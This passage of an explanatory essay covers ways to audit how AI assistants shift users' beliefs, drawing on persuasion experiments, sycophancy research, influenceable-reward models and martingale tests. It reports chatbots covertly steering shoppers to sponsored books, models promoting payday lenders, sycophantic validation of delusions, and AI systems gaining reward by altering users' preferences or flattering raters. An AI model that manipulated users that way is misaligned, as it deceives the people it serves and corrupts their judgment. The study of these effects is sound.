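This kind of test is easy to get wrong. In the team's first attempt, the model classifying the answers ran out of space before it could label them. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, but an earlier study of a similar model implied about 65%, so an auditor who published the 4.7% figure would have cleared a heavily biased assistant.

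*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, reports two experiments on how such advice affects real people. A total of 2,012 regular eBook readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, some using an ordinary search page and others a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so in every version a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

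| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant is scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average across participants. Even with the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias.

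With the persuasive chatbot, the one book in five that was sponsored attracted 61.2% of choices, while the other four shared 38.8%, or 9.7% each. A book was about six times as likely to be chosen if the software had marked it as sponsored. Sponsorship was random, so the books' quality can't explain the difference. The chat format can't explain much of it either, because people using the chatbot with neutral descriptions chose sponsored books only slightly more often than people using the search page.

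The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Labels may help, but they left most of the effect in place. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part in different weeks, so this comparison is slightly less reliable than the others.

People can be steered to a book without being harmed by it. Participants could keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead, and between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and 1.2 points in the search group. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) rightly warns against using the product a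 model selects to measure what the buyer gains or loses. All the books came from readers' lists of the decade's best, so a random recommendation was unlikely to be terrible. Other products, such as payday loans, are riskier. When Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, the ten open-weight models did so in 95.8% of replies to users in financial trouble.

### Changing who is asking

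Who the user is can also affect an answer when it shouldn't. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real chatbot conversations with 1,396 people whose age, gender, ethnicity and religion were on record. They added the same set of questions after each conversation, such as whether a symptom required medical attention, and had two open-weight models answer yes or no. They then checked whether people in different groups got the same answer, regardless of whether it was correct.

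The models' answers often changed with the user's demographics. One model, Llama 3, responded differently to Black and White users on a little under half of the medical questions, even though a doctor had confirmed that the users' demographic characteristics were irrelevant to those questions. On politically charged factual questions, the models leaned toward conservative answers for older users and liberal answers for younger ones.

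These shares probably overstate how often ordinary users would get a different answer. Kearney and colleagues selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and so easiest to sway. They also counted any statistically significant difference, and in a dataset this large even tiny differences can be significant. Past conversations also contain more than a person's identity. If older participants talked more about politics, the models may have responded to the topic instead of the speaker's age. A stricter test would change one detail, such as a stated age, and keep every other word the same.

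In a separate experiment with a later Llama model, *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that the model's answers changed with the user's stated identity, while its internal factual knowledge stayed stable. This resembles the flight test, where the models recommended the cheaper flight once users asked for a neutral comparison. Better training data wouldn't obviously help in either case, because the models already had the knowledge but didn't use it consistently.

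### Compared with what?

Every counterfactual test needs a baseline. The simplest is to give people no AI, but people who can't use an assistant usually turn to other sources, which then influence them.

Research on recommender systems, which choose what appears in a feed, offers a more ambitious baseline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalising systems that change people's tastes to make those people easier to satisfy. Tastes also change without such pressure, so the paper defines *natural preference shifts*, ideally the changes that would occur if someone could see all the available content and choose freely. Since nobody can, the paper approximates this with a recommender that shows items at random.

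They tested the idea on simulated users. The table shows how well the items matched users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under the random recommender.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
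| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first system looks best if its effect on people's tastes doesn't matter, and worst by either of the other standards. Because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that such a system would benefit from changing preferences, the numbers don't show how common this is in real feeds. They also acknowledge that both baselines can flag harmless changes. For example, the baselines would penalise an assistant for teaching someone to enjoy opera.

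For beliefs, the equivalent would be what people conclude from randomly chosen sources. That removes the assistant's choice of material, but the sources may be slanted too. If manufacturers write most web pages about a drug, a random sample of those pages will favour the drug.

In the drug example, C's users end with a credence of 70%. The credences for the last two baselines below are invented. The 48% is the earlier estimate of what users would believe if C had included the unfavourable trial.

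| Baseline | Users' credence under the baseline | C's apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | +30 points |
| A fair answer with the unfavourable trial | 48% | +22 points |
| Randomly chosen web pages | 60% | +10 points |
| A search engine that puts advertisements first | 75% | −5 points |

C looks helpful compared with no AI, because the drug works and C's users moved toward the truth, but harmful compared with the fair answer, because C made them overconfident. C's maker could also truthfully say that C promotes the drug less than a search engine does.

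The book experiment has the same ambiguity. People using the chatbot that hid its intentions chose sponsored books 20.7 percentage points more often than chance, but 20.5 points less often than people using the openly persuasive chatbot. A company that switched from the openly persuasive chatbot to the one that hid its intentions could report that it had cut sponsored choices by a third.

The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone choosing between an assistant and a search engine needs to compare those two. An auditor looking for a slant needs the fair answer as the baseline, since the other baselines mix the assistant's slant with the value of having any information. Results for at least two baselines, chosen before the experiment, are worth publishing because a company could otherwise pick whichever makes its product look best.

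### Neutral answers and irrelevant facts

Using a fair answer as the baseline requires deciding what counts as fair. Giving both sides equal space is a common choice, but it risks false balance. If good evidence supports 95% confidence in a claim and a balanced answer leaves people at 50%, an assistant that moves them to 95% will seem to have pushed them by 45 points.

Where there is no correct answer, even balanced suggestions aren't neutral in their effects. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 38% of the sentences people wrote without AI were critical of social media and 28% were favourable. An assistant that suggested equal numbers of each might well have made their posts more positive. Whether that would have corrected a bias or introduced one depends on whether the mix people write unaided should count as the standard.

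Deciding that a factor is irrelevant also takes judgment. In the experiment, sponsorship carried no information about the books only because Salvi and colleagues had assigned it at random. Some of the chatbots presented it as a sign of quality, which was false. In a real market, companies might spend more to promote products they expect buyers to like, so sponsorship could be weak evidence of quality. A company that makes this argument about its own assistant should have to show that its sponsored products are better.

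Identity is harder still, because it is relevant only to some questions. A user's age has no bearing on whether the climate is warming, but it can change the safe dose of a drug. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation* proposes removing only the irrelevant details from a question before the model answers, then adapting the style to the user. Someone still has to decide which details are relevant. For medical symptoms, Kearney and colleagues could ask a doctor, but no comparable expert can say whether a user's religion should affect an assistant's answer about assisted dying. Some people would want an answer that takes their faith into account, and others would regard that as telling believers what they want to hear.

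## Asking whether users would endorse the change on reflection

One response to such disagreements is to let each user decide. An assistant's influence is then acceptable if the user would give it *reflective endorsement*, meaning they would approve of it after learning how it came about and thinking it over. This test seems to need no answer key or list of facts that a fair answer must include, so an auditor could apply it to religion as easily as to medicine. But people often express approval without knowing how they were influenced or thinking it over, so their stated approval may not show what they would endorse on reflection.

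### Philosophical sources

The idea comes from work on autonomy, or governing oneself. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of the craving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Frankfurt held that people act autonomously when they wholeheartedly want to act on the desire that moves them. On a strict version of this view, an addict who would rather resist lacks autonomy, while one who doesn't mind the addiction is autonomous, even if neither could stop.

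John Christman added that whether an attitude is really a person's own depends on how they came to have it, not only on how they feel about it now. If an assistant frightened someone into a belief that they now hold contentedly, the fright would count under Christman's test but not under Frankfurt's, which depends only on the contentment.

Both accounts mainly concern desires and values. Beliefs differ because someone who learns that the evidence for a belief was invented will usually stop holding it, whether they want to or not. Telling people how an assistant influenced them can therefore change the belief that the auditor is asking them to endorse.

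Critics have also objected that "identifying" with an attitude is ambiguous. It can mean admitting that the attitude is part of you or approving of it, and most people have traits that are fully their own but that they don't much like. A questionnaire has the same problem, because the same person can answer "Is this still your view?" and "Are you glad you came to hold it this way?" differently.

A deeper problem is that the test leads to a regress. If a desire is a person's own only because they endorse it, something must make the endorsement their own too, and a further endorsement would need the same support. Anderson's *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of reply. Frankfurt and others look for a structure of attitudes that can end the regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first appealed to "decisive commitments"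 and later to satisfaction, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. Christman and others instead set conditions on the process of reflection, for instance that nothing has distorted it. The second reply is more useful to an auditor because a deceived person can still be satisfied in this sense.

It is hard to tell whether something has distorted a person's reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a person brainwashed into endorsing a motive, perhaps so skilfully that the endorsement even responds to reasons. Requiring the right kind of history would exclude this case, but it is very hard to say which histories are acceptable without already relying on the idea of autonomy. This makes the test nearly circular for an auditor, who has to identify manipulation before trusting the endorsement that was supposed to help identify it.

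### When an AI can change the person who judges it

People also disagree with their earlier selves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up content with her diet, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

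The paper puts this problem into mathematics. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, an AI repeatedly observes the state of the world $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. Over $H$ steps, the AI's total score is

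$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This is incomplete until someone chooses which $\theta$ to use to evaluate each step. If one way of behaving is best according to every $\theta$ the person could reach, the choice makes no difference. Otherwise the situation is *normatively ambiguous*, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing $\theta$.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates each showing at −100, but once converted he rates it at +100. Doing nothing counts as zero.

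Under *real-time reward*, Bob judges each step by the preferences he has at that moment. The AI loses 100 points on the first showing, regains them on the second, and is ahead from the third onwards. Converting him is therefore optimal whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. The paper proves a more general result for simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If the AI can eventually get more reward per step from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, changing them is optimal in any sufficiently long interaction.

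Under *final reward*, Bob as he is at the end judges everything in retrospect, which makes converting him worthwhile even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues think standard chatbot training on human ratings resembles this, because raters compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can then gain by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences (*initial reward*) protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, under this rule the AI should keep him one, and convert him back if he loses interest. The rule also doesn't always preserve the initial preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however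 miserable he became.

Four of the other notions have different flaws:

| Notion | How it works | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Uses the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Can still push Derek into poetry, and gives up on improving people's preferences |
| Constrained real-time | Uses current preferences, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
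| Myopic | Considers only the next step | Can favour clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later |
| Privileged | Uses one set of preferences, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |

The eighth, ParetoUD, lets the AI influence someone only if every self that person could become would find the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the options that pass, it picks one where no alternative is better for some selves and worse for none. This rules out converting Bob, but in his case it rules out everything else as well. A single unreasonable possible self can veto a change that all the others would welcome.

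The formal model also leaves out part of reflective endorsement because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, a person in it can't directly express a preference about being influenced. Bob might not mind the conspiracy theories much but still object to being converted. They also note that a different story with the same numbers can reverse people's intuitions. If the AI got a man who dreads exercise to take up running, and he came to love it, most people would call that help, though the mathematical structure could be identical to that of Bob's case.

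### Asking straight after the conversation

The usual ways of measuring endorsement have the same problems. Ratings given during or just after a conversation resemble real-time reward, delayed ratings resemble final reward, and consent in advance lets the user's initial self decide.

Immediate ratings are the easiest to collect, but people can dislike an assistant for reasons that have little to do with its reliability. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an unmodified GPT-5.4-mini with versions given one of three personalities. On a benchmark where a simulated user kept pressing for another answer, the version built for accuracy answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model and 8.7% for a strongly flattering version. Then 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day week with one of these versions, and 198 others used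 one for feedback on their emails.

People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and they trusted it less than the unmodified model. The flattering versions got no better ratings than the unmodified one, which was already quite agreeable. The conversations concerned opinions and emails, so participants probably weren't penalising accuracy itself. They may have disliked having problems in their reasoning pointed out, which the accurate version was also instructed to do. Even so, a company that chose between these versions by user ratings would have rejected the most reliable one. Immediate approval had a similar weakness in the conspiracy experiments described earlier, where people rated the misleading AI's arguments more highly.

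### Distorted beliefs in everyday use

The largest study of this problem outside the laboratory is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less true to their own values, or their actions less consistent with those values. (Losing a skill doesn't count by itself.)

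A transcript rarely reveals what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI confirms a delusion, say, or makes up information.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral verdicts to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the answer.
- **Action distortion:** the user delegates personal decisions, for example by sending a romantic message exactly as the AI wrote it.

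One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest from none to severe. The grade was within one level of a human's in over 95% of the validation cases, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale. The first model also discarded a little over 10% of the moderate and severe cases, so the reported rates are probably slightly low.

Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The risk also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind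 of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

In the cases of reality distortion, the AI rarely invented anything. Most often it agreed too readily with what the user already thought, including claims that intelligence agencies were watching them or that they were prophets. Because users commonly asked for this validation and then built on it, these cases are awkward for a test based on user endorsement.

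In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. One group of about 50 such cases included people who ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of these beliefs. Most still expressed the belief and showed no regret. People who had sent messages written by the AI often objected sooner. Signs of this second kind of harm appeared in 0.018% of conversations. In a similar-sized group of these cases, many people regretted the message at once, and some said it hadn't sounded like them. The team found no confirmed cases involving value judgments, which may only mean that people don't notice or mention them.

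Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got an above-average share of thumbs up, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average for conversations with signs of actions or value judgments that weren't the user's own. That last result is partly circular, because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify those conversations.

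We can't tell from the ratings whether distortion *causes* approval, because they cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. People who click on feedback buttons may also differ from other users. Still, if users found this kind of influence obvious and unpleasant, we would expect lower ratings. The researchers also undercounted regret, because they could see it only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so a user who felt it a month later would appear satisfied.

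The rate of potential distortion in the rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The team couldn't tell how much of the rise came from changes in the models, the users or who chose to give feedback.

Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues used one to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. So ordinary training with a preference model may not make such replies much more common, but it doesn't reliably reduce them either.

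### Influence that people don't notice or don't mind

People can't object to influence they haven't noticed. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order, and gave their opinion at each stage. The researchers varied whether each source was favourable or unfavourable. Opinions shifted toward the AI summaries, more so when a summary was negative or came before the reviews.

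Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reliance that people don't recognise. That seems plausible, but participants were rating helpfulness, not influence. A shopper could know that a summary had put them off a camera and still find the reviews more useful.

In other cases people do feel the influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug company stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought. Any pull toward it was therefore steering in the narrow sense, although all the rankings were defensible. With the same recommendation and evidence, the share of people who reconsidered their ranking rose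 from 35.0% to 59.2% when the AI framed its arguments around the participant's background and values.

Those who got the tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI detectably better or worse on any of seven measures, including trust and correctness. Apparently they noticed the influence and didn't hold it against the AI. Calling this informed endorsement would be a stretch, since they presumably didn't know that the ranking had been assigned arbitrarily. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) also mentions research in which users mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviours for ordinary assistance.

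### Asking again after disclosure

The obvious remedy is to tell people what happened and ask again, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* did. Only about a third of the persuaded shoppers had at first wanted to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, and that share fell by about 5 percentage points after they were told. The net drop was roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep it.

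Many participants also learned that their book wasn't sponsored, so they had little reason to reconsider. In the openly persuasive group, 61.2% had chosen a sponsored book. If those participants were the only ones who reacted, the fall among them was about 8 points.

Someone can keep a book and look forward to reading it, yet still resent the sales pitch that led them to choose it. The way researchers disclose the influence also matters. The fall was just as large among people who had seen warnings and "Sponsored" labels while shopping. The researchers suggest that these people learned more from the final debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, than from the labels. The word "manipulation" may also have swayed them.

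*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure during the conversation. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version that added that this could harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the AI, but neither significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

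The contrast in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's sense of being in the right by a similar 0.08 and 0.09, which was not. The 95% intervals for the second outcome include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, more than the 0.15 the team had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. The warnings may well have had a small effect on influence. Ibrahim and colleagues do show that the effect wasn't large, so a belief that persists after a warning may have persisted only because the warning was weak.

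### Delayed ratings and advance consent

Waiting a few weeks before asking helps because by then the pleasant mood of the conversation has worn off and some of the consequences have arrived. But Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next, and the book experiment covered a single shopping session. Waiting also doesn't help if the influence lasts, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would still rate the AI highly a year later.

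Consent in advance avoids manufactured approval, because people give it before the influence begins. The participants in the book experiment had agreed beforehand to take part in studies involving deception, but that agreement covered so many kinds of deception that it is weak evidence they would accept any particular one. Someone who asks an assistant to talk them out of smoking consents much more specifically, to a particular conclusion and perhaps to a method. But they must still be able to change their mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person can govern herself while abandoning her earlier plans. If Alice cancels her diet, the assistant has to work out whether she has reconsidered or its own soothing words wore her down.

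A control group could partly stand in for the earlier self. An auditor would show the same transcripts, with the same disclosure, to people who had used the assistant and to similar people who hadn't, and ask both groups whether they would accept being influenced this way. If the users approved far more often, the conversation might have produced their approval. But the users might also have learned something that the control group hadn't, so a gap wouldn't prove manipulation, and the auditor would need to examine the conversations more closely.

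### The five assistants

Immediate ratings would probably not distinguish well between the five assistants in the drug example. B's users don't know that the trial is invented, and C's users don't know what is missing. A might get the lowest rating if people find evidence on both sides less satisfying than D's clear verdict.

Informed endorsement works better, as long as the auditor asks about the belief and the influence separately. The answers below are guesses about what most users would say.

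| Assistant | What users learn | Would they keep the belief? | Would they approve of the influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It fairly presented both sides | Yes | Yes |
| B | It invented the trial | No, back to about 40% | No |
| C | It left out an unfavourable trial | Partly, down to about 48% | Mostly no |
| D | It gave no reasons, and they have stopped checking | Yes | Divided |
| E | It was fair, but the drug doesn't work | No | Yes |

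E's users can give up the belief without blaming E, which seems right. D is a harder case because some of its users only wanted a verdict and would happily keep trusting D, while others would be alarmed to learn that they no longer check its verdicts. An auditor who told users only about the missing reasons, and not about their own habits, would probably hear fewer complaints.

### How much reflection, and on what information

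Demanding too much reflection would disqualify nearly everything people believe, including most of what they learned at school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults must have for the concept to be useful, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. It also reports the complaint that some theories portray the autonomous person as a cold, detached calculator. It seems reasonable to require more reflection when the stakes are higher. A moment's thought is enough for choosing a novel, but a decision about surgery deserves a full explanation and a few days.

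What to tell users is more contentious. If the auditor reveals that the drug works, some of B's users may feel grateful and forgive the invented trial, so it is better to ask about the method before revealing the outcome. To tell C's users what C left out, somebody has to know about the missing trial and judge that it mattered. Asking for informed endorsement therefore still requires much of the factual work it seemed to avoid, except where the disagreement is purely about values.

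This test must settle whether a user's endorsement counts when the user was misled. If an assistant exaggerates the risks of smoking and a user who quit as a result is later sincerely grateful, rejecting that user's endorsement looks paternalistic. Philosophers who argue that autonomous people must form their desires independently of others' control face a similar objection, that they are deciding for others which ways of life count as free.

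But the user could only endorse the exaggeration afterwards, because it wouldn't have worked if they had known about it. The assistant took the risk that they wouldn't forgive it, and it would take the same risk with everyone who asked. Even if nine in ten users were grateful, the tenth would still have a legitimate complaint. Specific consent in advance is a better basis, as when someone asks for a frightening pep talk and knows it will exaggerate. Even then, people can waive only their own objections. A voter who doesn't mind having been misled about a candidate can't accept that on behalf of everyone else the election affects.

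## Contested questions that have no answer key

Researchers have no agreed truth against which to score voters' opinions on questions such as whether to tax wealth or how fast to close coal plants. There are two proposed substitutes for an answer key. One checks whether people's credences change the way they would through honest learning. The other compares the AI's effect on opinions with the effect of having a random sample of the public study and debate the same question.

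### How far a learner's credence should move

If someone revises their credences by Bayes' rule, their expected later credence in a claim equals their present one. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*. If a voter is 40% sure that a wealth tax would raise money, and expects tomorrow's debate to leave her at 50% on average, she already has reason to move to 50% today. The debate may well change her mind, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel out.

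Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a test from this property that requires neither the right answer nor the evidence people saw. Suppose a credence goes from $p$ to $q$. Its *movement* is the squared change, $(q-p)^2$. The *uncertainty* at any credence $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof subtracts one from the other:

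$$(q-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - q(1-q)\big]$$

$$= (2p-1)(p-q)$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2p-1)(p-q)\big] = (2p-1)\big(p-\mathbb{E}[q]\big) = 0$$

The second line is algebra, and the third uses the martingale property, $\mathbb{E}[q]=p$. This means that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, become surer, and people who become very sure should have changed their minds a good deal.

Users in the drug example went from 40% to 70%, a movement of 0.09 (the change squared). Their uncertainty, p(1 − p), fell by 0.03, from 0.24 to 0.21. The movement was three times the fall in uncertainty, but this is no sign of steering, because A's users made the same move on good evidence. Had equally strong evidence counted against the drug, they would have fallen to 16%. For the average to stay at 40%, the favourable result must have had a probability of four in nine. Movement and the fall in uncertainty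 are equal on average across both possible results, and a single question shows only one of them.

The table gives the averages over many questions for four invented patterns of change.

| Pattern of change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest evidence: from 40%, four in nine rise to 70% and five in nine fall to 16% | 0.072 | 0.072 | 1 |
| Every credence rises from 40% to 70% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 3 |
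| Flattery: credences of 40% fall to 20%, and those of 60% rise to 80% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Half the credences rise from 40% to 60%, and half from 60% to 80% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |

An auditor therefore has to pool many questions. A thousand users asking about one drug can't replace them, because those users all hear about the same trials. Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using an ordinary significance test only once the total movement reaches 3, which takes at least 34 separate shifts of 30 percentage points.

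The exception is a person whose belief in one claim swings wildly. For someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, total movement (the sum of squared changes in belief) should be 0.25 on average, and the chance that it exceeds 2.69 is at most 5%. Exceeding 2.69 would take 30 swings of 30 percentage points, so few chatbot conversations would reach it.

### Steering that passes and learning that fails

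In the last row of the table, someone has pushed every credence up by 20 points, yet the ratio is exactly 1. Pushing people toward 50% produces too much movement and pushing them away from it produces too little, so the two effects cancel out. The ratio also can't detect anything among people who start at exactly 50%, because $2p-1$ is then zero. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding a drift toward one answer. The simplest is to check whether the average change is zero. To use this test, the auditor must word every claim so that agreement favours the suspected interest, for example "the sponsor's drug is the better one".

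People can also fail the test without any AI. In data on more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found that beliefs moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty warranted. Careless reporting explains little of this. In one of their simulations, reporting errors that mostly kept reports within a 20-point band raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction only to 1.08. A more likely reason is that people misjudge evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An auditor who finds a ratio of 1.2 among an assistant's users would need to compare them with people who got their information elsewhere before blaming the assistant.

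A more awkward problem is that an assistant can cause people's beliefs to fail the test by correcting them. Believers in conspiracy theories started at an average of 82% in the debunking experiments described earlier. When someone drops from 82% to 71%, their movement is 0.012 and their uncertainty rises by 0.058. Many such drops would fail the test badly. The equality assumes that people's starting credences were reasonable, and these weren't. A failure shows that something was wrong with the starting beliefs, the evidence or the way people used it, but the test can't identify which.

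Steering can also pass without any cancelling errors. Economists call one form of it *Bayesian persuasion*. In the standard example, a judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever the chance of guilt is at least 50%. A prosecutor must report every test result honestly but can choose the test, and picks one that incriminates all guilty defendants and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result implies a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, twice as many as with a conclusive test. The judge knows how the test works and applies Bayes' rule correctly, so movement and the fall in uncertainty have the same average, 0.06.

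*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain how chatbots might lead rational users into delusions. The simulated user starts out 50% confident in a claim and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. The chatbot sees two facts per round, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, inventing it if necessary. The user applies Bayes' rule but believes the chatbot is impartial.

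With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, half of them did, and even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them, because it could still choose which true fact to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. If a warned user's expectations about chatbots are right on average, the martingale property means she can wrongly reach 99% in at most about 1% of such conversations. Real users are unlikely to have such accurate expectations.

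*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly argues that a Bayesian who receives only confirming evidence becomes surer without getting closer to the truth, and it tests this with people trying to discover a rule with an AI's help. A coherence test could catch the naive user's drift toward whatever she already thinks, because that drift resembles the flattery row of the table. The test would not catch an assistant that invented evidence for and against claims in the right proportions, whatever the facts, because its users' credences would rise and fall just as an honest learner's do.

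### Testing the models' own beliefs

So far, researchers have applied these ideas mostly to what language models themselves say. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked at how a model's stated confidence changes while it reasons. A second model rated the confidence expressed at different points in the text, from 0 to 1. The team then fitted a straight line to the changes:

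$$q - p = \beta_0 + M p + \text{error}$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a Bayesian, because the starting credence shouldn't predict the change. A positive slope means that credences that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. He and colleagues call this *belief entrenchment*.

The study tested six models with three kinds of instruction on forecasting questions, decisions about academic papers, and opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope of belief change against starting belief was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and question type. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the forum's value-laden questions. At a slope of 0.103, a starting belief ten points higher predicts a change about one point more positive.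 This effect is small for one step but can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling models to think critically barely reduced the average slope.

He et al. also found that setups with larger violations had worse Brier scores on forecasts, which suggests the measure detects a real fault. They could not establish the same link for academic papers. Some of the entrenchment may also have a less troubling explanation. A writer who already knows the conclusion often starts cautiously and finishes firmly, and a rater would record this as growing confidence even if the writer's view never changed.

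In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), models predicting coin flips roughly satisfied the martingale property over short sequences but clearly violated it over longer ones. *BASIL* (2025) uses a more demanding test to study sycophancy. It asks a model for its prior credence and for how likely the evidence would be under each possibility, calculates the credence that Bayes' rule requires, and compares this with the credence the model reports.

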